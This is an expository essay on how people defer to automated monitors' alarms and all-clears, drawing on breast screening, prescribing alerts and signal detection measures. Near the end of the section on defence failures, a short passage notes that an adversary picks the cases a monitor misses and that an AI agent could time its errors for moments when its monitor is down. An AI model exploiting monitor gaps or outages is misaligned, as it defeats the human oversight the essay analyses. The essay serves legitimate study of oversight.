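# Human deference to machine all-clears and machine alarms

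## What an alarm and an all-clear are, and how deference to them can be compared

A monitor here is any automatic system that checks cases or actions and may raise an alarm. Examples include cockpit computers that watch engines, software that reads X-ray images, scanners that search bags for weapons, and classifiers that check the actions of AI agents. When a monitor raises no alarm, its silence amounts to an all-clear, and some monitors also display a message that nothing is wrong. The person working with the monitor has to decide how far to believe each of these signals, and deference means believing either one.

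In breast screening, a radiologist examines X-ray images of each woman's breasts and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe software that marks areas of these images that might be cancerous and that the radiologist might otherwise overlook. Suppose the software marks a spot on one scan. The radiologist studies the spot and has to judge whether it is a tumour or harmless tissue. The next scan has no marks. She notices a faint density that is probably harmless and moves on. An observer who sees only that she moved on cannot tell whether the missing mark settled her doubt or whether she would have passed the scan without the software.

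The designers of such software offer the marks as aids to attention with no diagnostic value, and they do not intend a missing mark to settle anything. Under the procedure that Alberdi and colleagues describe, a radiologist who has already decided to recall a woman should not reverse that decision because the software left no mark. People may nonetheless be unable to look at an unmarked scan without drawing a conclusion from the absence.

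### Four outcomes and two predictive values

Each scan either contains a tumour or does not, and the software either marks it or does not. That makes four outcomes. A mark on a scan with a tumour is a hit. No mark on a scan with a tumour is a miss, and here the miss is the monitor's; the radiologist may still find the tumour herself. A mark on a healthy scan is a false alarm, and no mark on a healthy scan is a correct silence. (Real software marks places, so it can mark the wrong spot on a scan that does contain a tumour. Treating each scan as simply marked or unmarked ignores this.)

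The monitor's sensitivity is the share of real problems for which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases for which it raises one. The base rate is the share of all cases that contain a real problem.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans show tumours. This invented proportion is far higher than a screening clinic would see, but it keeps the numbers readable. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the software produces 80 hits, 20 misses, 90 false alarms and 810 correct silences.

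Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate both start from the truth about the scan, which the radiologist does not have. She has the mark or its absence, and needs to reason back from it. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that there is a problem, given an alarm. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that there is no problem, given an all-clear. Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning a conditional probability around, gives both:

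PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

NPV = ((1 − false-alarm rate) × (1 − base rate)) / [((1 − false-alarm rate) × (1 − base rate)) + ((1 − sensitivity) × base rate)]

In the invented set the PPV is 80 out of 170, or 47%, and the NPV is 810 out of 830, or nearly 98%. A tumour is therefore about as likely as not when the software makes a mark, and very unlikely when it doesn't. Much of this difference comes from the base rate, since the same software has a lower PPV and a higher NPV where tumours are rarer.

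### Compliance and reliance

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that trust in a warning system may have two dimensions, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting as if there is a problem because the system raised an alarm. Reliance means not acting, or not checking for a problem, because it raised none. If a cockpit has a light that warns of ice in the carburettor, a pilot who acts against ice when the light comes on is complying, and one who stops watching for signs of ice because the light is dark is relying. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, built the distinction into a general analysis of how people respond to warnings.

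Under both definitions, the person must respond as they do because of the signal. In their account of Meyer's terms, Alberdi and colleagues stress that a person relies on an all-clear only if it is the reason they take no action. A pilot who does nothing about ice because she never thinks about it is not relying on the light.

Reliance can also take more than one form. A radiologist may search an unmarked scan less thoroughly and never see the tumour. Or she may search as carefully as ever and see the faint density, but require stronger evidence before she recalls the patient. Psychologists would say she has raised her cutoff, the amount of evidence she needs before saying that a problem is present. Alberdi and colleagues treat these as separate ways of missing the same cancer. They need separate remedies. Making her write down a provisional judgement before she sees the marks, for example,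 might make her search thoroughly again without lowering her cutoff.

A monitor can also lead people to act against its signals. *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* (Vashitz, Meyer and colleagues, 2009) lists four possible responses to the reminders that medical software gives physicians: compliance, reliance, reactance and spillover. In reactance, a reminder makes the physician less likely to act. In spillover, the physician acts more often even where no reminder appears. A radiologist who grows warier of every scan after a month of studying marks would show spillover, because her behaviour on unmarked scans would have changed in the direction opposite to reliance.

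### Omission and commission errors

A second pair of terms, omission error and commission error, comes from research on automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) follows earlier work in defining this bias as using automated cues in place of vigilant searching and thinking. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes the two kinds of error that the bias can produce. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automatic aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong alarm or instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

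According to Alberdi and colleagues, undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. The two pairs of terms match only loosely, because compliance and reliance describe how a person treats a signal whether or not it is correct, while the error terms apply only when the monitor was wrong. A radiologist who recalls a woman because of a mark has complied in either case, but the recall was right if the mark was on a tumour and a commission error if it was on harmless tissue. Counting only errors therefore leaves out every occasion on which deference helped.

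Not every omission error comes from reliance. False alarms take time to examine, and a tired or hurried radiologist may overlook an unmarked tumour because she was busy ruling out marks elsewhere. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this can happen to someone who does not trust the software at all, and that calling such lapses "complacency", as is usual, blames the person before anyone has established the cause. A radiologist may also dismiss a correct mark because it is surrounded by obviously false ones. The cancer is missed, as in an omission error, but in this case the software raised an alarm and the radiologist did not comply with it.

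People also overlook things without machines, so, as Skitka recognised, counts of omission errors have to be compared with how often people miss things unaided. She held that commission errors allow no such comparison because they are logically possible only with an automatic aid. The term does apply only when there is an aid, but people can make the same mistake without one. Radiologists working without software, for example, also recall healthy women. Lyell and colleagues, who treat withholding a safe medicine after a false alarm as a commission error, also count the safe medicines withheld by prescribers who had no alarms. The two kinds of error can be compared when both have a baseline.

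### What "defer more to all-clears" might mean

People are often said to check alarms and accept all-clears. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) repeats a version of this claim about medicine. It says that clinicians accept a machine's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence, and that the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. "Strongest" could mean at least three things, and the invented scans can show the differences between them. Suppose the same radiologist could read all 1,000 scans twice, once without software and once with it, with no memory of the first reading during the second.

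| Outcome of the software's check | Scans | Recalls without software | Recalls with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit (tumour, marked) | 80 | 56 | 70 |
| False alarm (healthy, marked) | 90 | 9 | 36 |
| Miss (tumour, unmarked) | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Correct silence (healthy, unmarked) | 810 | 40 | 24 |

One reading of the claim concerns how often people follow each signal, but following a signal is weak evidence of deference when the person would have reached the same answer alone. With the software, this radiologist recalls 106 of the 170 women with marked scans (62%) and passes 798 of the 830 unmarked scans (96%), so she follows all-clears far more often than alarms. However, most of the unmarked scans are healthy and look healthy, and she passed 780 of them without the software.

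Deference can also be measured by how far each signal moves her judgement from what it would have been unaided. The marks raise her recalls from 65 to 106 of 170, or 24 percentage points, while the silences raise her passes from 780 to 798 of 830, or two points. By this measure, the alarms have the larger effect. The same reversal appears when only her mistakes are counted. Her omission rate is higher than her commission rate, since she misses 12 of the 20 unmarked tumours (60%) and recalls 36 of the 90 falsely marked scans (40%). Without the software, however, she overlooked 10 of those tumours and recalled 9 of those healthy women, so the software's silences added two errors and its false alarms added 27.

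Percentage points are not a neutral scale either. Unaided, she had recalled only 50 of the unmarked scans, and the silences cut those recalls by 36%. The marks cut her 105 passes on marked scans by 39%. By this measure, the two signals had nearly equal effects. Which kind of deference is larger therefore depends on the scale, which is one reason some researchers compare cutoffs instead of percentages. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, for example, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) score each kind of deference by how far the cutoff moves from its unaided position, so a score of zero means the signal made no difference.

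The claim may also be about how well deference to each signal survives the monitor's errors. Wiczorek and colleagues derive from Meyer's analysis that compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV, because once the reliability of silence is known, how often alarms are right has no bearing on a case without an alarm. But people may not judge the two signals separately. False alarms could reduce trust in the monitor as a whole, including its silences, and misses could reduce trust in its alarms. It is also possible that only one of these errors affects trust in the other signal.

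Users who lose trust in a monitor's alarms can be wrong to trust its silences less. If a designer makes a monitor raise alarms on weaker evidence, it gives more false alarms but misses fewer real problems. Its silences are then more reliable, though a user annoyed by the false alarms may trust them less. How much people defer to a machine is also separate from how long they keep deferring after it makes errors. A radiologist might clear every doubtful scan that the machine leaves unmarked, but stop doing so after learning of one missed cancer. The same radiologist might keep recalling women with marked scans despite hundreds of false alarms.

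None of these comparisons establishes whether the deference is warranted. That depends on the signal's predictive value, the consequences of the two possible mistakes, and what the person could find out by looking further. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, attribute the trouble with automation to people's failure to rely on it appropriately, which can mean relying on it too little as well as too much. In the invented example, the radiologist finds 66 of the 100 tumours alone and 78 with the software, but she also recalls 11 more healthy women. With the software, she finds 14 tumours she would have missed because they are marked, and misses two she would have found because they are not. Part of her reliance is sensible, since a clinic can recall only so many women. Alberdi and colleagues call it reasonable to raise one's cutoff for unmarked cases when marked ones are producing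 more recalls. Still, the average gain does not help the two women whose tumours she now overlooks.

These comparisons can give different answers even for the same reader, monitor and set of scans. A study that finds more omission errors than commission errors therefore does not contradict one that finds that alarms shift judgement more than silences do. Evidence from aviation, radiology and security screening has to be sorted first by which comparison it makes, and then by whether the people studied were wrong to defer.

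The sorting matters for AI because people increasingly see only what an automatic monitor passes to them. The radiologist opens every scan, marked or not, but someone who oversees AI agents may be responsible for far more actions than anyone could read, and so may open only those that raised an alarm. In that case, nobody looks at the actions that got an all-clear, so there is no unaided human judgement to compare the result with.

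## When believing the all-clear is the correct response

A radiologist who doubts most marks and accepts almost every unmarked scan may be right to do both, simply because real problems are rare. In breast screening, *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) puts cancers at less than 1% of the women screened.

If 60 of 10,000 scans show cancer, software with 85% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate will mark 51 of the cancers and miss 9. It will also mark 994 healthy scans and leave 8,946 unmarked. So 51 of the 1,045 alarms are right, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 5%, and 8,946 of the 8,955 all-clears are right, a negative predictive value (NPV) of about 99.9%.

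Both signals are informative. Before she sees the software's output, the chance of cancer on any scan is 0.6%. A mark raises that chance eightfold, to about 5%, and the absence of a mark cuts it to a sixth, or 0.1%. She is therefore right to doubt most marks, and rejecting 95% of the alarms while accepting all the all-clears does not show that she is biased. Alberdi and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "normative reliance". Users learn, correctly, that an unmarked image probably has no target in it, and they search it less. Alberdi and colleagues expect this most where examining every mark already takes much of the user's effort.

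The asymmetry reverses when problems are common. If half the scans showed cancer, the same software would have a PPV of 89% and an NPV of 86%, so its alarms would be slightly more likely to be correct than its all-clears. The two values are equal when about 46% of scans show cancer. This matters for interpreting experiments, because researchers usually need a much higher share of problems than occurs in real work to finish a trial in reasonable time. Strigini and colleagues describe a trial of breast-screening software that used a set of scans enriched in this way, and warn that the enrichment may itself change how readers perform.

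### The cost of looking further

Believing that a scan is probably healthy does not settle whether to stop looking at it. Checking an unflagged case pays when

remaining risk × loss from a miss × chance that checking finds the problem > cost of checking

The two signals differ in every term except the loss. A radiologist can check an alarm by looking at one marked spot, but to check an all-clear she may have to search the whole image, and she will have to search all of it if there is nothing to find. Suppose that examining a mark takes half a minute and catches 95% of the marked cancers, while a full search takes four minutes and catches 80% of the unmarked ones. Examining all 1,045 alarms would take under nine hours and find 48 cancers, or about 11 minutes per cancer. Searching all 8,955 unmarked scans would take nearly 600 hours and find seven, or about 83 hours per cancer.

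Avoiding a late diagnosis is surely worth more than 83 hours of a radiologist's time, so the full search is still worthwhile in screening. A comparable search would be absurd for a spelling checker, where a miss leaves one misspelt word in a document, even though the NPV might be 99.9% in both cases.

Between a full search and none lies a shorter one. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should spend checking a draft written by AI. Let q be the chance that the draft contains an error, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, and L the minutes saved by finding it now instead of later. In the first minute of checking, the chance of a find is roughly q/κ, so that minute is worth qL/κ minutes. It pays only if q is above κ/L. Beyond that point each further minute finds less, because a searcher who was going to find the error has probably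 found it already, and the best total checking time is

κ × ln(qL/κ)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes and L is 590, so the threshold is about 0.85%. With those values, the radiologist should spend no time on an unmarked scan (0.1% risk) and nearly nine minutes on a marked one (4.9%). If a miss were ten times as bad, she should spend just under a minute on the unmarked scan and about 20 on the marked one, even if the mark did not narrow her search. High stakes are therefore not a reason to treat the two signals alike.

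*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes the same falling returns: early checking catches the obvious errors, while deeper checking means recomputing the work or consulting an expert. It also treats the worker and the institution separately, as they have different interests in the outcome. The person who spends the four minutes checking is seldom the one harmed by a missed error. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), shallow review becomes rational, even for someone who means to be careful, once the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It also reports a study of why people accept wrong AI output, in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient to them.

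*A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) describes an experiment in which checking took very little effort. Sixty students earned points by keeping a mouse pointer inside a moving box. They could earn more by switching to a hidden window and responding when a cart there was full, and a monitor sounded a tone when it detected a full cart. The experiment used four monitors that were equally good at telling full carts from others but differed in how readily they sounded, with sensitivities from 67% to 91%. One had the 85% sensitivity and 10% false-alarm rate of the example above. The students answered about 97% of the tones and also kept checking when there was no tone, with no significant difference between monitors.

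Zuniga and colleagues attribute this to how little effort it took to switch windows. That fits the rule, since an easy check is worth making even when the risk is low. The result is weaker evidence that people adjust to the risk itself, because the students with the least sensitive monitor had more reason to check unprompted but apparently did so no more than the others. However, nobody told them about the monitor's misses, and with sixty people split among four monitors, the study could have failed to detect a modest difference.

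### How much the team catches

Less checking of all-clears means fewer problems found, and a short formula gives the size of the loss. Consider only the cases that contain a real problem. The monitor flags a share s of them, its sensitivity, and the person catches a share c of those. The monitor says nothing about the remaining 1 − s, and the person catches a share r of these. The team detection rate is the sum of the two routes:

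D = s·c + (1 − s)·r

Strigini and colleagues write the same equation in terms of misses. With s at 0.85 and c at 0.95, D is about 93% (56 of the 60 cancers) if r is 0.80, 87% (52) if r is 0.40, and 82% (49) if r is 0.10. The monitor alone would catch 85% (51) if the clinic recalled every woman with a marked scan, including the 994 healthy ones. A reader who catches 80% unaided would find 48.

If the reader goes from searching carefully to barely searching, the team misses only six or seven more cancers, because r affects only the 15% of cancers that the monitor misses. Once r falls below about 0.28, the team catches fewer cancers than the monitor alone would, but never fewer than the unaided reader. If she stopped opening unmarked scans altogether, D would still be 81% and she would save nearly all of her searching time, which is probably as strong a numerical case for accepting all-clears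 as anyone will find.

That case depends on c. If the marks did not help her, she would still catch 80% of marked cancers, and any fall in r below 0.80 would make the team worse than the reader alone. She is justified in searching less elsewhere only if the monitor makes her better at the cases it flags.

The formula also shows the limits of a better monitor. Each point of added sensitivity raises D by only c − r points, since the person would have caught some of those problems anyway, and D can never exceed the larger of c and r. Strigini and colleagues suggest c − r as a measure of how closely the reader's success follows the machine's. They caution against treating it as the machine's effect on the reader, because it also depends on which cases the machine misses.

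### When the defence fails

The software in the example misses 15% of cancers and the unaided reader misses 20%. If their misses were unrelated, both would overlook 3% of cancers, about two of the 60. For two searchers who look separately, Strigini and colleagues give the general rule:

P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the software tend to be hard for the reader too. At worst, all 9 cancers that the software misses are among the 12 that the reader would miss, so she could search every unmarked scan carefully and find none of them. Her search would then waste time and provide no added assurance. To find those cancers, she would need different evidence, such as another view or another test.

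Shared difficulty can also make a careful reader look careless. In a worked example by Strigini and colleagues, which uses invented but realistic figures, the software misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. Of the cancers the software misses, the reader also misses 18% of the easy ones and 90% of the difficult ones. If difficult cases make up a tenth of all cancers, r is 54%, but if they make up a fifth, r is 39%, even though the reader behaves identically in both settings. Separating this from an effect of the all-clear requires measuring how readers perform on the same scans without the software, as studies in radiology have done.

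An average NPV can mislead the reader for the same reason. If easy and difficult scans had the same base rate and false-alarm rate, an all-clear on a difficult scan would leave nearly six times as much risk as one on an easy scan. A reader who can recognise difficult scans should therefore search them more carefully when they are unmarked. In the example, developers would also help the team more by improving the software on difficult cancers, even though only a tenth of cancers are difficult. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on difficult cancers lowers the team's miss rate from 18.9% to 17.1%, while the same cut on easy cancers lowers it to 18.7%.

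A monitor can also get worse. Suppose a clinic installs new X-ray machines and the software's sensitivity falls from 85% to 40%, while its false-alarm rate and the reader's habits stay the same.

| Share of unflagged cancers the reader catches (r) | Team detection rate, monitor at 85% | Team detection rate, monitor at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 93% | 86% |
| 0.40 | 87% | 62% |
| 0.10 | 82% | 44% |

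The reader who had almost stopped searching unmarked scans gave up about ten points of detection while the software worked. Now she is 42 points behind the careful reader and far below the 80% she would manage alone. Little in her daily work would warn her, because the software still marks 1,018 scans instead of 1,045 and its NPV falls only from 99.9% to 99.6%. When problems are this rare, a high NPV is nearly guaranteed, so it doesn't show that the software works.

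Noticing the change requires checking many unflagged cases. Lijo calculates that a person who wants 95% confidence that an error rate is below some threshold needs about three divided by that threshold in audits that find no errors, or 352 drafts for the 0.85% in his example. By the same rule, showing that the risk after an all-clear is under 0.1% would take about 3,000 thoroughly searched scans with no cancer in any of them. Underestimating the error rate is also worse than overestimating it. In Lijo's model, with κ at 5 minutes, someone who thinks the rate is ten times lower than it is can lose up to 33.5 minutes per draft once the later effects of missed errors are counted, whereas someone who thinks it is ten times higher wastes about seven.

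Even a clinic that noticed the failure at once might find that its readers could no longer do the work. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that decides how much practice to give its human checkers. In the model, a better automatic checker makes human skill less valuable while the automatic checker works, so the organisation gives people less practice. In their illustration, an organisation with the most informative automatic checker detects 99.3% of errors in normal running but only 21.5% when that checker first fails. With the least informative one, detection falls from 86.8% to 75.0%.

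The decision makers in that model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because it lowers their expected costs, and the gap shrinks to six points within ten periods as people retrain. Gan and Gan distinguish minimising expected cost from guaranteeing a minimum level of detection. Keeping detection above 50% through any failure would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker. These results come from a model, and there is less evidence from practice. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI assistance. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the patients could account for some of the fall. Unlike the clinic with the new X-ray machines, the modelled organisation also knows when its checker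 is down.

Smugglers, unlike tumours, can learn what the screening software misses. Once they do, the base rate and sensitivity measured on last year's bags are a poor guide to the bags that now pass without an alarm. Because the smuggler chooses the case, the relevant measure is the lowest detection rate on any kind of case he can produce, not the average over cases. In the example of Strigini and colleagues, the team catches 81% of cancers overall but only about 40% of the difficult ones, and an adversary would send only difficult cases. He could also choose when to send them. Gan and Gan raise the possibility, in connection with AI safety, of errors timed to coincide with interruptions in checking. An AI agent could do this if it could recognise when its monitor was down.

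### Complacency or sensible sampling

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to calling people complacent when they fail to notice what an automatic aid has missed. They argued, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that poor system design may be at fault instead.

Someone with several displays to watch can look at only one at a time, so she will miss some failures however well she divides her time. If a pilot looks at an engine gauge every 30 seconds and a fault shows for 10, she will catch a third of such faults. Missing the other two-thirds is not evidence of her attitude. To call her complacent, an investigator has to show that she looked less often than the risk and her other duties warranted. Wickens and Dixon, as reported by Alberdi and colleagues, go further and argue that operators may know an aid is unreliable and still rely on it to keep their attention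 for other work.

On the other side, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency is real and arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Moray could accept this, since competition for attention makes sampling necessary. He would find it harder to explain a finding that Gan and Gan take from the same review, that experts also miss problems an aid fails to flag and that neither training nor instructions have prevented this. Someone who was only weighing risk against effort should change her behaviour on learning that the aid is unreliable.

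In Skitka's experiments on simulated flight tasks, as Alberdi and colleagues recount, participants knew that the automatic aid was imperfect and that all the other instruments were completely reliable. Many still followed the aid when it was wrong and the instruments contradicted it. Reading an instrument takes some attention, but it is difficult to see how saving a glance could justify acting against a gauge known to be right. The sampling defence applies much better to missed problems than to these errors.

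Settling the matter for missed problems requires a standard of good monitoring. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built one for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, found the strategy with the lowest penalty, and compared it with what participants in earlier experiments had done. The results partly support both sides. People working with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, and the automation's reliability didn't justify this, because the best sampling strategy in the model was the same whether the automation was reliable or not. But their monitoring became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

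Later researchers have moved towards Moray's standard but kept the word "complacency". Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring" and treat a person's tendency towards it as a trait that varies between people and differs from trust. On that definition, a missed problem is no longer proof of complacency. Someone has to work out how much monitoring is optimal, which requires judging how bad a miss would be.

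People who check equally little may do so for different reasons. Aerossurance describes work by Gemma Innes-Jones that separates people who do not perceive a risk from those who perceive it and tolerate it. Lijo finds the same problem in a study of consultants who used AI on a task that it handled badly. They worked faster than consultants without AI but were wrong more often, perhaps because they trusted it too much or because little was at stake for them in the experiment. He suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the true error rate. Higher stakes should make people who had been saving effort look harder, and knowing the error rate should do the same for people who had misjudged the risk. If neither change makes them search unflagged cases more carefully, the sampling defence explains little of their behaviour.

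## How deference in each direction is measured

An investigator has to measure how much a reader defers to a monitor's silence before judging whether the reader defers too much. How often the reader follows each signal does not measure deference, because the reader might have given many of the same answers without the monitor.

The investigator also needs a control condition in which a person works without the monitor, because comparing her answers after alarms with her answers after all-clears doesn't show which signal made the difference. Suppose all the cases contain a problem and are equally hard, and she catches 90% of the problems after an alarm and 50% after an all-clear. The all-clear accounts for most of that gap if she catches 85% unaided, but the alarm does if she catches 55% unaided.

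Wiczorek and colleagues credit this point to *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders*, which tested its measures on a large reminder system for patients with cardiovascular disease. The physicians showed compliance with the reminders but no reliance on their absence.

Most recent studies of AI advice use a person's first answer on each case as the baseline for that case. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 had people decide, see the AI's advice, then decide again. This works poorly for all-clears, because people have already searched before giving their first answer, so the all-clear comes too late to cut the search short.

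*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers also cannot infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. When problems are rare, that excludes nearly every all-clear. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the radiologist's unaided answer differed from the software's on 105 of the 170 marked scans but on only 50 of the 830 unmarked ones. The first answer may not stay independent of the AI either, since von Felten and colleagues noticed in their experiment that repeated use of an AI could change the answers people gave before seeing its advice. The usual scores in this research sort answers by whether the AI was right or wrong, not by whether it raised an alarm or gave an all-clear.

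### Measuring the shift in a person's cutoff

To score deference as a movement of the cutoff, Wiczorek and colleagues start from two shares: the person's hit rate, which is the share of real problems that she reports, and her false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases in which she reports a problem. (Both describe the person here, whereas sensitivity and the false-alarm rate in the earlier examples described the monitor.) The cutoff is

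C = −0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. A low C means that the person needs little evidence before she reports a problem. With one value of C for work without the monitor, one for cases with an alarm and one for cases with an all-clear,

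compliance = C(control) − C(alarm)

reliance = C(all-clear) − C(control)

Take a reader with these results:

| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After an alarm | 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.70 |
| After an all-clear | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

Her compliance is about 0.70 and her reliance about 0.82. Percentages would have given conflicting answers, because silence shifted her responses more than an alarm did among real problems (30 points against 15) but less among harmless cases (15 points against 20).

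A second quantity from signal detection theory, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). It measures how well she tells problems from harmless cases. Her d′ is 1.68 without the monitor and 1.64 after an all-clear, so she still tells them apart about as well but requires more evidence before she reports a problem. If she instead passed half the unflagged cases without reading them and read the rest as usual, her hit rate after an all-clear would be 0.40 and her false-alarm rate 0.10. Her reliance score would be nearly the same, at 0.77, but her d′ would be only 1.03, a difference that an investigator who looked only at cutoffs would miss.

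The same theory also gives the shift that a good decision maker would make. Her best cutoff depends on the odds that there is a problem and on the relative costs of the two possible mistakes. An alarm multiplies the odds by the monitor's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate, and it leaves the costs alone. If the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to hers, then

best compliance = ln(sensitivity / false-alarm rate) / d′

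best reliance = ln((1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − sensitivity)) / d′

where sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are again the monitor's. The base rate and the costs drop out because they affect the control cutoff just as much. For the breast-screening software with 85% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, and a reader whose d′ is 1.68, the best compliance is 1.27 and the best reliance 1.06. So even in a clinic where 95% of the alarms are false and 99.9% of the all-clears are right, the two signals should move her cutoff by similar amounts.

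### When less accurate alarms removed reliance

Wiczorek and colleagues used these measures with 60 students who searched for the digit 3 among nine blurred digits. Each image appeared for two seconds, and half contained the target. The students completed two blocks of 40 images alone and two blocks of 100 with a monitor, which showed a red cue for a target or a green cue for no target before each image. A correct answer earned ten points, and either kind of mistake lost ten. The students learned after each image whether they had been right.

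Every monitor in this experiment made both kinds of error, whereas monitors in earlier experiments had made only one. For half of the students, the NPV stayed at 0.90 and the PPV was either 0.75 or 0.95. For the other half, the PPV stayed at 0.90 and the NPV was either 0.75 or 0.95. The researchers wanted to know whether the accuracy of one signal would affect how students responded to the other.

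The accuracy of the all-clears made no significant difference to compliance, which stayed above zero in every group. The accuracy of the alarms did affect reliance. Students relied on the green cues when the PPV was 0.95, but their reliance was indistinguishable from zero when it was 0.75, although the green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. By the formula above, both groups should have shifted their cutoffs equally far after a green cue. Wiczorek and colleagues conclude that reliance is the less robust of the two responses. This result fits poorly with the claim that people accept all-clears and check alarms, since poor alarms led the students to disregard accurate all-clears.

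Each comparison involved 30 students, which is too few to rule out a modest effect of the NPV on compliance. In a block with a PPV of 0.75, only about four of the roughly 38 images with green cues contained a target, so each student's hit rate after an all-clear depended on those few images. The three researchers later analysed response times from the same experiment. After a correct green cue, the students with the less accurate alarms answered about 0.4 seconds faster than they had without cues, and the other group answered about 0.9 seconds faster. Practice may explain part of this, because each block with cues followed one without. But the all-clears may have sped up even the students whose cutoffs they did not shift.

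In every group, the students would have scored better by following the cues and ignoring the images, so they did not defer too much overall. The weaker monitors alone had a d′ of 1.93, and the students using them reached about 1.5.

One proposed explanation for the asymmetry is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. This cannot fully explain it here, because every all-clear had its own green cue and the students heard about each mistake. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so any loss of trust in the monitor reduces reliance first. They point to an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses reduced reliance disproportionately. A fall in the NPV from 0.98 to 0.93 cut reliance by about a quarter, while the PPV had to fall from 0.9 to 0.7 to cut compliance as much.

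In terms of odds, though, those two changes are nearly the same size. After an all-clear, the odds of safety fell from 49 to 1 to about 13 to 1, and after an alarm, the odds of a problem fell from 9 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. Both fell by roughly three-quarters, so one would expect people who treat the two signals alike to reduce their deference to each by a similar amount.

A later experiment, reported in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), found no significant difference between compliance and reliance. Eighty students were asked to sort out faulty products by the length of a bar on the screen, with help from a monitor whose positive and negative predictive values were equal, at either 0.9 or 0.7. Because the two values rose and fell together, the experiment could not show whether poor alarms alone would have reduced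 reliance.

### Prescribing with faulty software

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues tested both directions in the same people. In a simulated prescribing system, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees ordered medicines for nine invented patients. Every patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. The software checked nothing for three patients, warned correctly of the dangerous medicine for three, and for the other three gave no warning about the dangerous medicine but raised a false alarm about a safe one on the same list. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and the researchers had told them to check a built-in drug reference.

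| Measure | Silence about a dangerous medicine | False alarm about a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with faulty software | 77.8% | 64.3% |
| Errors with no software | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Rise in errors | 28.7 points | 56.9 points |
| Share of otherwise correct responses lost | 56% | 61% |
| Shift in cutoff | about 0.5 | about 1.6 |

Compared with the students' error rates without any software, the false alarms raised errors by twice as many percentage points as the silences did. The first row alone makes silence look more harmful, because the students made more omission errors than commission errors, but they already missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines without software and seldom withheld a safe one. Interruptions and longer lists of medicines made no detectable difference to either effect.

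The difference in baselines also limits that comparison, because omission errors could rise by at most 51 points and commission errors by 93. The two losses are close as shares of the responses that would otherwise have been correct. The cutoffs in the last row again show more deference to alarms than to silence. They are rough because they combine answers from the scenarios with correct and with faulty software. The students withheld 91.7% of the dangerous medicines and 64.3% of the safe ones after an alarm, and 22.2% and 5.3% after silence.

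A larger response to alarms than to silences was partly justified. Over the six patients seen with the software running, three of its six alarms were correct, and it missed a dangerous medicine in three of its 22 silences. Those rates would justify moving the cutoff more than twice as far after an alarm as after a silence. But the students could not have known the rates, and they had heard that the alerts were highly accurate.

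The system also made an alarm easy to obey. The alert included a reason for the warning and let the student either remove the medicine or override the alert with a written justification. To act against the software's silence, a student had to suspect a medicine unprompted and look it up. Some of the 56.9 points may therefore be due to the convenience of removing a medicine. The figure for silence is also flawed, because the false alarm appeared on the same list as the miss. A student who had just removed one medicine may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. To separate these effects, an experiment would need to put misses and false alarms on different lists and make following the software and going against it equally laborious.

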